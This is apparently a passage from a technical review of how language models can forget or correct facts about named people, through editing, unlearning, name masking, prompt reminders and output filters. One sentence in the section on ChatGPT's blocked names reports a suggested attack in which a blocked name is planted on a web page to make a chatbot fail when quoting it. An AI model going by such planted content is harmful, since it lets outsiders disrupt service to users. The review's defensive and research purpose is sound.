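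*AlphaEdit* (2024) adds a constraint to protect other knowledge: the change to the weights, Δ, must satisfy ΔK₀ = 0, where K₀ contains the keys the engineer wants to preserve. The unrelated person in the table already meets this condition, since the edit adds nothing to that person's output. The constraint cannot protect a namesake with the same key as Harkelby, because any change that leaves the namesake's output alone also leaves Harkelby's uncorrected.

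### Forgetting without breaking the model

Unlearning usually gives the model no new fact. Training instead pursues two goals, making certain text less likely and keeping everything else the same. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to August 2026, write the quantity to minimise as

J = λ₁ × forgetting loss + λ₂ × retention loss + γ × distance from the original weights

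The forgetting loss is high while the model still produces the unwanted facts, and the retention loss is high if the model gets worse at other things. The weights λ₁, λ₂ and γ set how much each part counts. Raising λ₁ usually removes more of the unwanted facts but also does more damage to the model's other abilities.

The simplest forgetting loss uses gradient ascent to raise a text's negative log-likelihood, which ordinary training lowers. For a text with probability p, this quantity is −log p, which has no upper limit. It is about 0.7 when p is 0.5, 4.6 when p is 0.01 and 9.2 when p is 0.0001, so training can keep raising it long after the model has stopped producing the fact. Every extra step changes weights that the model also uses for ordinary language. In sample outputs from *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023), a model trained with gradient ascent answered questions with only blank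 space.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as the model forgets. If r is the current probability of the unwanted text divided by its original probability, NPO multiplies the gradient ascent step by

2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ)

where β is a setting that the developer chooses. With β = 1, the multiplier starts at 1 and falls to about 0.02 once the text is a hundredth as likely as before. Training therefore slows down by itself, although it can still do damage.

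Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to prefer one text over another. To make a model unlearn facts about a person, Jin and colleagues paired true descriptions of the person with fabricated ones and trained the model to prefer the fabricated ones. This is alarming when the person is real, because it deliberately teaches the model falsehoods about them. Rejection tuning is safer in this respect, because it trains the model to answer "I do not know the answer" to questions about the person.

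### Retraining as the reference

The cleanest solution is to retrain the model without the data. Xu and colleagues define exact unlearning as producing the same distribution of possible models as retraining would, so matching the retrained model's answers to a finite set of questions is not enough.

Pretraining takes too long for a company to repeat for each deletion request. The company would also have to find every document that contributed to the fact it wants to remove, which Jin and colleagues compare to searching for a needle in a haystack. Researchers therefore mostly use retraining as a reference in small experiments, where they control the data.

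Even a model retrained without any data about a person may give false answers about them, because removing a fact does not teach a model to admit ignorance. In *FAME* (2025), which uses fictional actors, the model trained without certain actors answered questions about them incorrectly, as expected.

### Results on real people

RWKU is the main test of unlearning on real people. Jin and colleagues chose 200 of the most famous people with Wikipedia pages and wrote 13,131 prompts about them. Some are ordinary questions, some are sentences with a blank to fill in, and over half are designed to get around the unlearning, for example by using another language or offering multiple choices. Another 11,379 prompts test related facts that the model should keep. The score measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the output.

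The main experiment removed knowledge of 100 people from Llama 3 8B, one person at a time. Han and colleagues later ran editing methods on the same benchmark, with "unknown" as the new answer. They also tested their own method, consistency-aware editing. The table combines the results.

| Method | Facts about the person (lower is better) | Related facts (higher is better) | General trivia (higher is better) |
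|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 79.6 | 90.7 | 53.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 | 52.5 |
| DPO | 41.9 | 55.2 | 25.8 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 41.2 |
| Rejection tuning | 33.1 | 67.4 | 59.3 |
| MEMIT | 26.6 | 76.4 | 52.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.1 | 84.1 | 53.0 |
| Consistency-aware editing | 15.9 | 72.2 | 52.1 |

No method removed all the target facts, and those that removed more generally damaged related facts more. AlphaEdit did the least damage but left most of the target facts in place. DPO was the worst overall. It removed no more than gradient ascent and halved the model's score on general trivia, probably because training on fabrications taught the model to make things up.

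Rejection tuning affected some types of prompt much more than others, which its average score does not show. The model's score on direct questions fell from 76.4 to 13.4, but its score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell only from 85.9 to 72.7. The model had learned to decline questions but could still supply the facts when the prompt looked different. Sentiment and ranking tasks also look different from questions about the person, so rejection tuning might have little effect on them.

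Handling many requests is harder still. When Jin and colleagues tried to remove several people at once, gradient ascent began to make the model collapse at 30 people. DPO and NPO did not make the model forget people while preserving its normal performance. Rejection tuning was more stable. Han and colleagues removed five people in sequence and found that the earlier removals held, but five is far fewer than the number of link removal requests Google receives each month.

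These tests used models from 2024 with at most 8 billion weights, and everyone in the benchmark is famous. Information about a less prominent person might be easier to remove because the model has learned less of it, or harder because nobody can say what the model has learned.

### Methods that need no original training data

A company answering a request will rarely have a tidy set of documents about the person, so RWKU supplies only the name. Jin and colleagues had the model write passages about each person to use as the text to forget. With gradient ascent, these passages removed about as much knowledge of the person as Wikipedia passages (41.9 against 41.4) and did much less damage to knowledge of related facts (79.0 against 68.1). The researchers think the generated text is closer to what the model has learned. For an obscure person, however, the model might invent the passages or write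 about someone else with the same name, and training would then target the wrong information.

Han and colleagues' method turns each fact Wikidata records about a person into several prompts and selects the most informative ones. For each selected prompt, it calculates the internal change that would make the model answer "unknown." These changes can conflict and leave some facts in the model, so a penalty keeps them close to their average. The method needs only tens of prompts per person, but it works less well when a prompt refers to the person without using the name. It also requires a Wikidata entry, which most private individuals lack.

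*Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for image models that keeps a separate record of each person in an external memory. To forget someone, the operator deletes their record and briefly retrains the rest, which is up to 54.8 times faster than full retraining. Although the title calls the method "data-absent", the retraining still uses one sample of the person and the data on everyone else. The memory also has to exist before the request to forget someone arrives, and no language model in use today is known to store people in this way.

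### Removing facts but not the person

A model can lose many facts about a person and still be able to identify them. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, tested this with models that handle both text and images. They trained the models on profiles of 60 synthetic people, removed five of them from the models, and then asked indirect questions. Some required the model to name a person from a document with the name masked, and others to identify someone from their relationships.

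One method reduced correct answers about the five people's attributes from 98.6% to 44.8% in a model with 4 billion weights, while correct answers about everyone else stayed at 93.7%. But the model's ability to reconstruct the same five people from several clues rose slightly, from 71.1% to 75.6%. Another method returned nearly every score to its level before the profile training, for the five people and the other 55 alike, so it had erased what the model had learned about everyone.

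### Related facts and other people

Correcting one statement can leave the claims that depend on it unchanged. If an engineer corrects what a model holds about Harkelby's conviction, the model may still state that he served four years in prison. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) found that changes spread more readily from general facts to specific ones than the reverse. Its tests covered subjects such as biology and history, but they suggest that correcting the verdict in one trial might not change a general description of Harkelby as a criminal.

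A model can also rebuild a removed fact from others. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) represents this as a path of supporting facts, whose strength is that of the weakest one:

C(path) = min[C(fact 1), C(fact 2), …]

Suppose the model has lost "Harkelby is a fraudster" but has confidence of 0.9 that Harkelby was the defendant in a certain trial and 0.7 that the defendant was guilty of fraud. The path from these two claims back to the lost one has a strength of 0.7. Removing either claim would break the path, but the second is true and concerns someone else, so the engineer should remove the first.

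Unrelated facts can change as well. In *Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (2024), Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues edited facts about people's gender, birthplace, citizenship, language and work. After the editing method MEMIT changed the recorded gender of one group, the small model GPT-J picked the right field of work for 7% of them, down from 24%. When another method, MEND, changed someone's recorded citizenship to an African or Asian country, GPT-J also became less confident about the citizenship of other Black and East Asian people from those regions.

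The literature search found no measurement of damage to namesakes, so the near-total overlap that ROME's formula implies remains a prediction. Forgetting one person may also weaken other people's privacy. *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025) cites evidence that after a developer removes some data, outsiders may more easily tell whether another person's data was in the training set.

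### New falsehoods

Methods that suppress a true fact often replace it with a false one. In an example from *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), a model trained to forget Stephen King answered that his first book was *The Sun Also Rises*, a novel by Ernest Hemingway. The paper presents this as a corrected output, although the original answer, *Carrie*, was right.

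Benchmarks can reward such errors. *PPU-Bench* (2026) asked models about Marlon Brando, who took part in the 1963 March on Washington. After unlearning, one model wrote that Brando had not publicly supported any civil rights position that year, and another added that he later regretted his silence. The benchmark marked both answers as safe because neither revealed that he took part. Someone in Brando's position might reasonably prefer the original answer to these false ones.

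Removing a false fact does not necessarily restore the true one. *RESTOR* (2024) started with a model that had learned errors about Nelson Mandela, including that he was a musician. After unlearning by gradient ascent, the model's answer for his occupation changed to writer, which the benchmark still marked wrong. Its answer for his birthplace also changed from Mvezo, which was correct, to Johannesburg.

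False familiarity may explain some of these errors, if unlearning weakens the facts about a person but leaves the signal for a known name active. Ferrando and colleagues did not test this on models that had undergone unlearning.

### Knowledge that comes back

A model may stop stating a fact while its weights still contain enough to recover it. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) warns that testing only a model's outputs can overestimate how much a method has removed, and recommends comparing the model's internal representations with those of a retrained one. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" and notes that harmless further training can bring suppressed facts back. This matters because developers keep training their models.

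Some researchers now test whether a model can relearn what was removed. *RepSelect* (2026) removed what a model had learned about ten people in the RWKU benchmark, trained the model again on half of the passages about them, and checked whether it could again fill in the blanks. A company could use the same kind of test before telling someone that their data is gone.

Compression could also undo a change. Developers often store weights with fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run. If an edit moves a weight from 0.512 to 0.508 and compression rounds to two decimal places, both values become 0.51 and the edit is lost. Small changes are the most vulnerable to this, though they also do the least damage to the rest of the model.

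### Whether the effect on judgements disappears too

Most of these tests check whether the model still states a fact. The literature search found no study that removes a fact about a named person and then measures sentiment labels, scores or rankings for that name. It is therefore unclear whether removing a fact would help someone whom a model marks down, and the closest experiments give mixed evidence.

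In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether claims inserted into a model carry over into other tasks. They inserted one false claim at a time into Llama 3.3 70B, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson had rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour, and then set tasks where the claim was only indirectly relevant. For a false claim about baking temperatures, one task was to write code for a smart oven. Claims inserted with AlphaEdit had little effect on these tasks. Training the model on 40,000 generated documents that treated the claim as true usually made the claim carry over, unless it was absurd.

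This suggests that a narrow edit might stop a model from calling Harkelby a fraudster without raising his low score in a ranking. Training on many documents would be more promising, but unless the researchers mixed in ordinary web text, the model tended to mention the new claim in answers to unrelated questions. It would not help Harkelby much if the model kept mentioning that he has never committed fraud. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, because the researchers had to break long, detailed claims into many short edits.

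Halevy and colleagues did measure tone, by having three annotators compare 252 pairs of descriptions that GPT-J wrote before and after MEMIT edits. After edits to gender, mostly from male to female, the descriptions became significantly more sexist, and one described the physicist Arthur Schawlow as "a female cat". After edits to citizenship, they became more xenophobic. Changing a single fact can therefore make a model's description of someone worse, because the new fact brings its own stereotypes. The edits replaced true facts in a weak model, so we can infer little from them about whether correcting a false accusation would improve a description.

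The closest study of unlearning and decisions uses bank customers' messages. In *DecisionUnlearn-Bench*, Wu and Lim (2026) trained models to sort messages into 77 categories, then repeated the training without any examples from four of them. The retrained models still chose the right category for 21 to 32% of the deleted messages, because the category names made the answer fairly obvious. That share fell to zero when meaningless codes replaced the names. Even after perfect deletion, a model can therefore make some of the same decisions without remembering the deleted examples.

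An unlearning method called SimNPO moved the original model about 59% of the way towards the retrained one when all 77 categories were available. The figure fell to 32% with a list of 12, made up of the deleted categories and others chosen at random. If the same holds for judgements about people, a model could pass a test with one set of labels and fail it with another.

The answer may well depend on the type of label. GPT-5.6 Luna filled in occupations from memory only for people it recognised, so removing a person's occupation from the model should stop this. Donald Trump's low sentiment scores probably come from a vast number of critical texts rather than any single fact. Removing everything about a person might not produce a neutral score either. Elbouanani and colleagues suspect that models fall back on associations with the first name when they have little other information.

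A name-swap test before and after the change would settle the matter for a given model. Let E be the average score with the real name minus the average with invented control names. Then

share of the effect removed = 1 − E(after) / E(before)

Suppose Harkelby's applications average 5.8 out of 10 and the same applications under invented names average 6.4, so E is −0.6. If an edit raises his average to 6.0 and the controls stay at 6.4, E becomes −0.4. The edit has then removed a third of the effect, even if the model now answers every direct question about him correctly. The experimenter has to score the controls again after the edit, because the edit may shift everyone's scores. Researchers could run this experiment now with only the sentences, control names and open-weight models from the audits of politicians.

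## Leaving the model unchanged: masking names, instructions and filters

An employer or researcher who uses a commercial model usually cannot edit its weights, but they can change the input text, add instructions, and check whether the answer depends on the name. A company that runs a chatbot can also block an answer before the user sees it. These measures leave the learned association in place, so they help only in the tasks where someone applies them.

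### Replacing names before the model reads them

In name masking, software finds the names in a text, replaces each with a placeholder, and puts the real names back afterwards. Suppose that in an article, Jonas Harkelby, the invented court reporter, watched Judge Edda Quill sentence Tom Brask. The model receives a version in which PERSON 1 watched Judge PERSON 2 sentence PERSON 3. A table stored outside the model links PERSON 1 to Harkelby, so if the model labels PERSON 1 a journalist, the software can attach that label to Harkelby's name.

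*LLM-FACETS* (2026), a framework for evaluating models on sensitive documents, offers several tools for finding names, including one that applies grammatical rules on the user's own computer and another, Presidio, that covers more than 20 languages. The framework replaces each person or place with the same numbered placeholder at every mention. Without the numbers, the text would not show who had sentenced whom. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reversible replacements, which keep people distinct, harmed performance less than deleting names or replacing them with general terms. Telling the model that the text was anonymised made no discernible difference.

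Software that finds names misses some of them. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) masked names throughout a training corpus, but 10 to 13% of the mentions of people, places and other named things remained. If software missed each mention independently 12% of the time, an article that named someone five times would have a 47% chance of keeping at least one mention (1 − 0.88⁵). Searching the text again for every name found at least once, including the surname alone, would catch many of the missed mentions. The missed names were more likely to be rare, and a model is less likely to recognise rare names, but that helps little if the purpose is to protect a private individual's privacy.

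When Wang and Song masked the names in their texts, the names' effect on GPT-5.6 Luna's occupation labels fell from 17.0 percentage points to zero, and the effects on age and country also disappeared. The effects had to disappear, because without the name, the text about Sheryl Crow and the text about her invented counterpart are the same prompt. The more informative result is that all three models still labelled occupation, age and country correctly at least 99% of the time when the text stated them. Their accuracy on gender, which the pronouns revealed, rose to 100%.

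### Using fictional names instead of placeholders

Replacing real names with fictional ones keeps a text natural to read. Elbouanani and colleagues proposed using the invented names from their 2025 study to reduce bias in sentiment labels. They describe the improvement in consistency as significant and the gain in accuracy as slight, but they show the change in a chart without giving an average. The scores for individual names give a better idea of its size, since their range was about a tenth as wide for fictional names as for real politicians.

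The remaining differences partly followed gender: women's names averaged +0.03 and men's −0.01. Three of the ten lowest-scoring fictional names were Vladimirs. One of the two lowest was János Sárközi, whose surname resembles that of former French president Nicolas Sarkozy. It is unclear whether the resemblance affected the score, but Elbouanani and colleagues recommend checking that invented names are not politically charged. Someone who does not need to preserve gender or nationality could avoid most of the problem by using the same few names in every text.

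### Where masking fails

Other details can identify a person whose name is missing. Elbouanani and colleagues rejected a sentence about Angela Merkel meeting Social Democratic leaders to negotiate a grand coalition, because it could not describe a politician from another country. Even without her name, a model could still infer who the sentence describes. The researchers also rejected a sentence containing "Merkozy", a nickname for Merkel and Sarkozy that a name finder could easily miss.

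One response is to test the masked text. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) describes a procedure for texts about companies:

1. A model masks the company's name and other identifiers.
2. A second prompt tests whether a model can still identify the company.
3. If it can, a model paraphrases the text and the test runs again.
4. If that fails too, the next round uses more aggressive prompts, up to three rounds in all.

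*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) uses a similar loop for personal attributes, rewriting a text until a model can no longer infer them or the process reaches a stopping point. Passing such a test does not guarantee that a model will judge the person neutrally, because it might fail to name them but still respond to a familiar description.

Thorough masking also removes evidence. The prompt for company texts masks locations, industries, products, dates and every number. On a job application, it would remove the years of experience and sales figures that an employer wants to assess.

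Some tasks depend on identity. Masking names would defeat the purpose of a request to rank conference speakers by reputation, for example. In the 2026 study of anonymisation, performance also fell sharply on RGB, a benchmark that relies heavily on retrieved documents. It improved for most models on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, probably because the models invented fewer facts.

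Masking cannot help when the model has to supply the names. A request for the leading experts on kidney disease contains no names to replace, so anyone the model fails to recall will still be missing from the list.

### Telling the model that the name may be shared

A user who keeps the name in the text can add an instruction. Wang and Song added a namesake reminder to the prompt, which said that the person might share a name with a public figure ("They are not that figure") and that the model should label only what the text stated about this person. The reminder reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's shortcuts on occupation, age and country to zero, which the standard prompt's instruction to use only the text had not done. Masking made a zero inevitable, but here the model could still read the famous name. The effect on occupation also disappeared for the held-out people.

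With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on gender fell from 85.9% to 77.7% when the text indicated the person's gender. The other two models' accuracy barely changed. Wang and Song attribute the fall to excessive caution, since the share of "cannot determine" answers rose from 8.0% to 11.2%. But that rise accounts for only 3.2 of the 8.2 percentage points, so most of the fall seems to come from wrong labels rather than caution.

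The reminder will also often be false. Wang and Song's texts described ordinary people with famous names, but a news article that names Sheryl Crow is usually about the singer. A more accurate version would tell the model to ignore what it knows about the person, whether or not they are famous. Wang and Song did not test this wording, or combine the reminder with the threats and rewards that had made the shortcuts more common, so anyone who uses a reminder should test it with their own prompt.

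### Comparing answers with and without the name

In the paired check, the user runs each text through the model twice, once with the name and once with it masked, and flags the text if the answers differ. In those cases, Wang and Song kept the masked answer. A false alarm is a flag on a text that did support the label.

| Model | Items flagged | False alarms | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
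| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.6% | 0.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 12.5% | 0.1% | 96.5% | 99.9% |

A flag does not prove that the model used a memory shortcut. The check flagged 6.3% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's items, even though that model had no shortcuts on occupation, age or country. Many of these flags probably concern gender, which the models often inferred from first names. Random variation could also have caused some of them, since each prompt ran only once.

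Running each text both with and without names doubles the number of queries. Wang and Song's rule uses the masked answer whenever the two differ, so the final label is always the masked one, and a user could get the same labels by masking every text and running it once. The second query shows how much the names matter, but a sample is enough for that. With 10,000 texts, masking all of them and running 500 again with the names takes 10,500 queries instead of 20,000.

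### Blocking a name in the output

Around the start of December 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name David Mayer. It stopped partway through its answer, erased the text and displayed an error message, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists five other names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

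The likely cause was a string filter, a rule that stops the answer when a certain sequence of letters appears. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that ChatGPT also failed when asked to read "reyam divad" from right to left. That request contained the name only in reverse, so the filter was presumably checking what the model wrote.

OpenAI first said that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake. The reasons for the other blocks are partly guesswork. Hood had threatened to sue over the false bribery claim, and Techdirt dates his block to about a month later, in 2023. ChatGPT had invented a scandal about Turley, but he told 404 Media that he had not sued OpenAI and that the company had never contacted him. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using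 the GDPR to have his data deleted. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, had made no such complaint.

A string filter cannot distinguish between people who share a name. One suggested target of ChatGPT's block on "David Mayer" was a theatre historian whom the authorities had once confused with a Chechen militant who used the name as an alias. If the block was meant for him, it also affected every other David Mayer. The filter could also miss someone who uses another form of their name. ChatGPT still answered questions about "David de Rothschild", whose full name is David Mayer de Rothschild.

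The filter also blocked answers that had nothing to do with a false claim. Zittrain, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2024), the Harvard research centre he directs, complained that ChatGPT failed at any question "for which my name is the answer". Asking who wrote *The Future of the Internet*, one of his books, would presumably have produced an error. Entrepreneur also mentions the concern that attackers could exploit the blocked names. For example, they might put one on a web page so that the chatbot fails when it quotes the page.

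OpenAI soon removed the block on David Mayer. When Entrepreneur tried again, ChatGPT replied that the name could refer to several people and asked for more context, which is a much better way to handle a shared name than blocking it. The other five names still produced errors at the time.

Even a filter that catches every spelling of Harkelby's name leaves the association in the model, which could still describe "the court reporter convicted of fraud" without naming him. A company could instead block only sentences that connect his name with the false claim that he was convicted. The chatbot could then discuss his articles, but the filter would have to recognise many wordings of the accusation.

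### What providers offer now

People with or without an account can now use a form to ask OpenAI to keep personal information out of ChatGPT's responses. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, the applicant must supply proof of identity, detailed reasons and links to specific chats that contain the information. The company weighs factors such as accuracy, sensitivity and the person's role in public life, and may refuse a request. It cannot independently investigate disputed facts, so a court decision or another authoritative source helps.

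The form is of little use to someone who has never seen the false answer. It also promises only to stop information from appearing in responses, which can be done without changing the weights. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, says the company considers requests to correct or remove false output in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". The policy does not cover content that OpenAI processes for business customers, so a job applicant scored by an employer through OpenAI's API would normally have to complain to the employer.

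Google's privacy page for Gemini, updated in October 2026, covers requests to correct inaccurate personal data in responses. In an archived privacy policy, Anthropic also accepts correction requests about false output but warns that it cannot guarantee accuracy. OpenAI also trains its models to decline requests for private details such as home addresses, which depends less on a list of names than a string filter does.

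### Choosing a remedy for three tasks

Suppose a researcher wants to use a model to record the occupation that each of 10,000 news articles gives for its main subject. Replacing names with numbered placeholders suits this task because the researcher can restore the names before analysing the results. Job titles should stay in because they are the evidence for the label. The prompt should allow "cannot determine" and define accuracy as faithfulness to the article. The researcher should also run a sample with the real names, including articles that never mention a job, to see whether the names change the labels. If the task were to label sentiment towards politicians, a title such as "US president" could identify the person and might need masking too.

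An employer screening applicants could replace each name with a candidate number and remove email addresses and links that contain the name. Pronouns may need replacing too, because they can reveal gender even when the name is masked. Distinctive achievements are harder to handle, because the model may recognise an applicant who describes founding a well-known company, but deleting the achievement would be unfair. The employer could ask the model to identify each applicant from the masked text, and have a person assess anyone it recognises, without using the model's score. An output filter would not help here, and the namesake reminder is a weaker choice because Wang and Song reported its effect on applicants' occupation labels but not on their leadership scores.

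When a user asks a chatbot who Jonas Harkelby is, the name cannot be masked. The chatbot should search for sources, ask which Harkelby the user means if there are several, and decline to answer if the sources do not clearly describe him. If the chatbot has already called him a fraudster, the company running it could block that accusation while looking for the cause. If the accusation comes from a web page, the company can exclude that page from the chatbot's search results. If the model makes the same claim with search turned off, the company would have to keep the block in place or try to change the model's weights.
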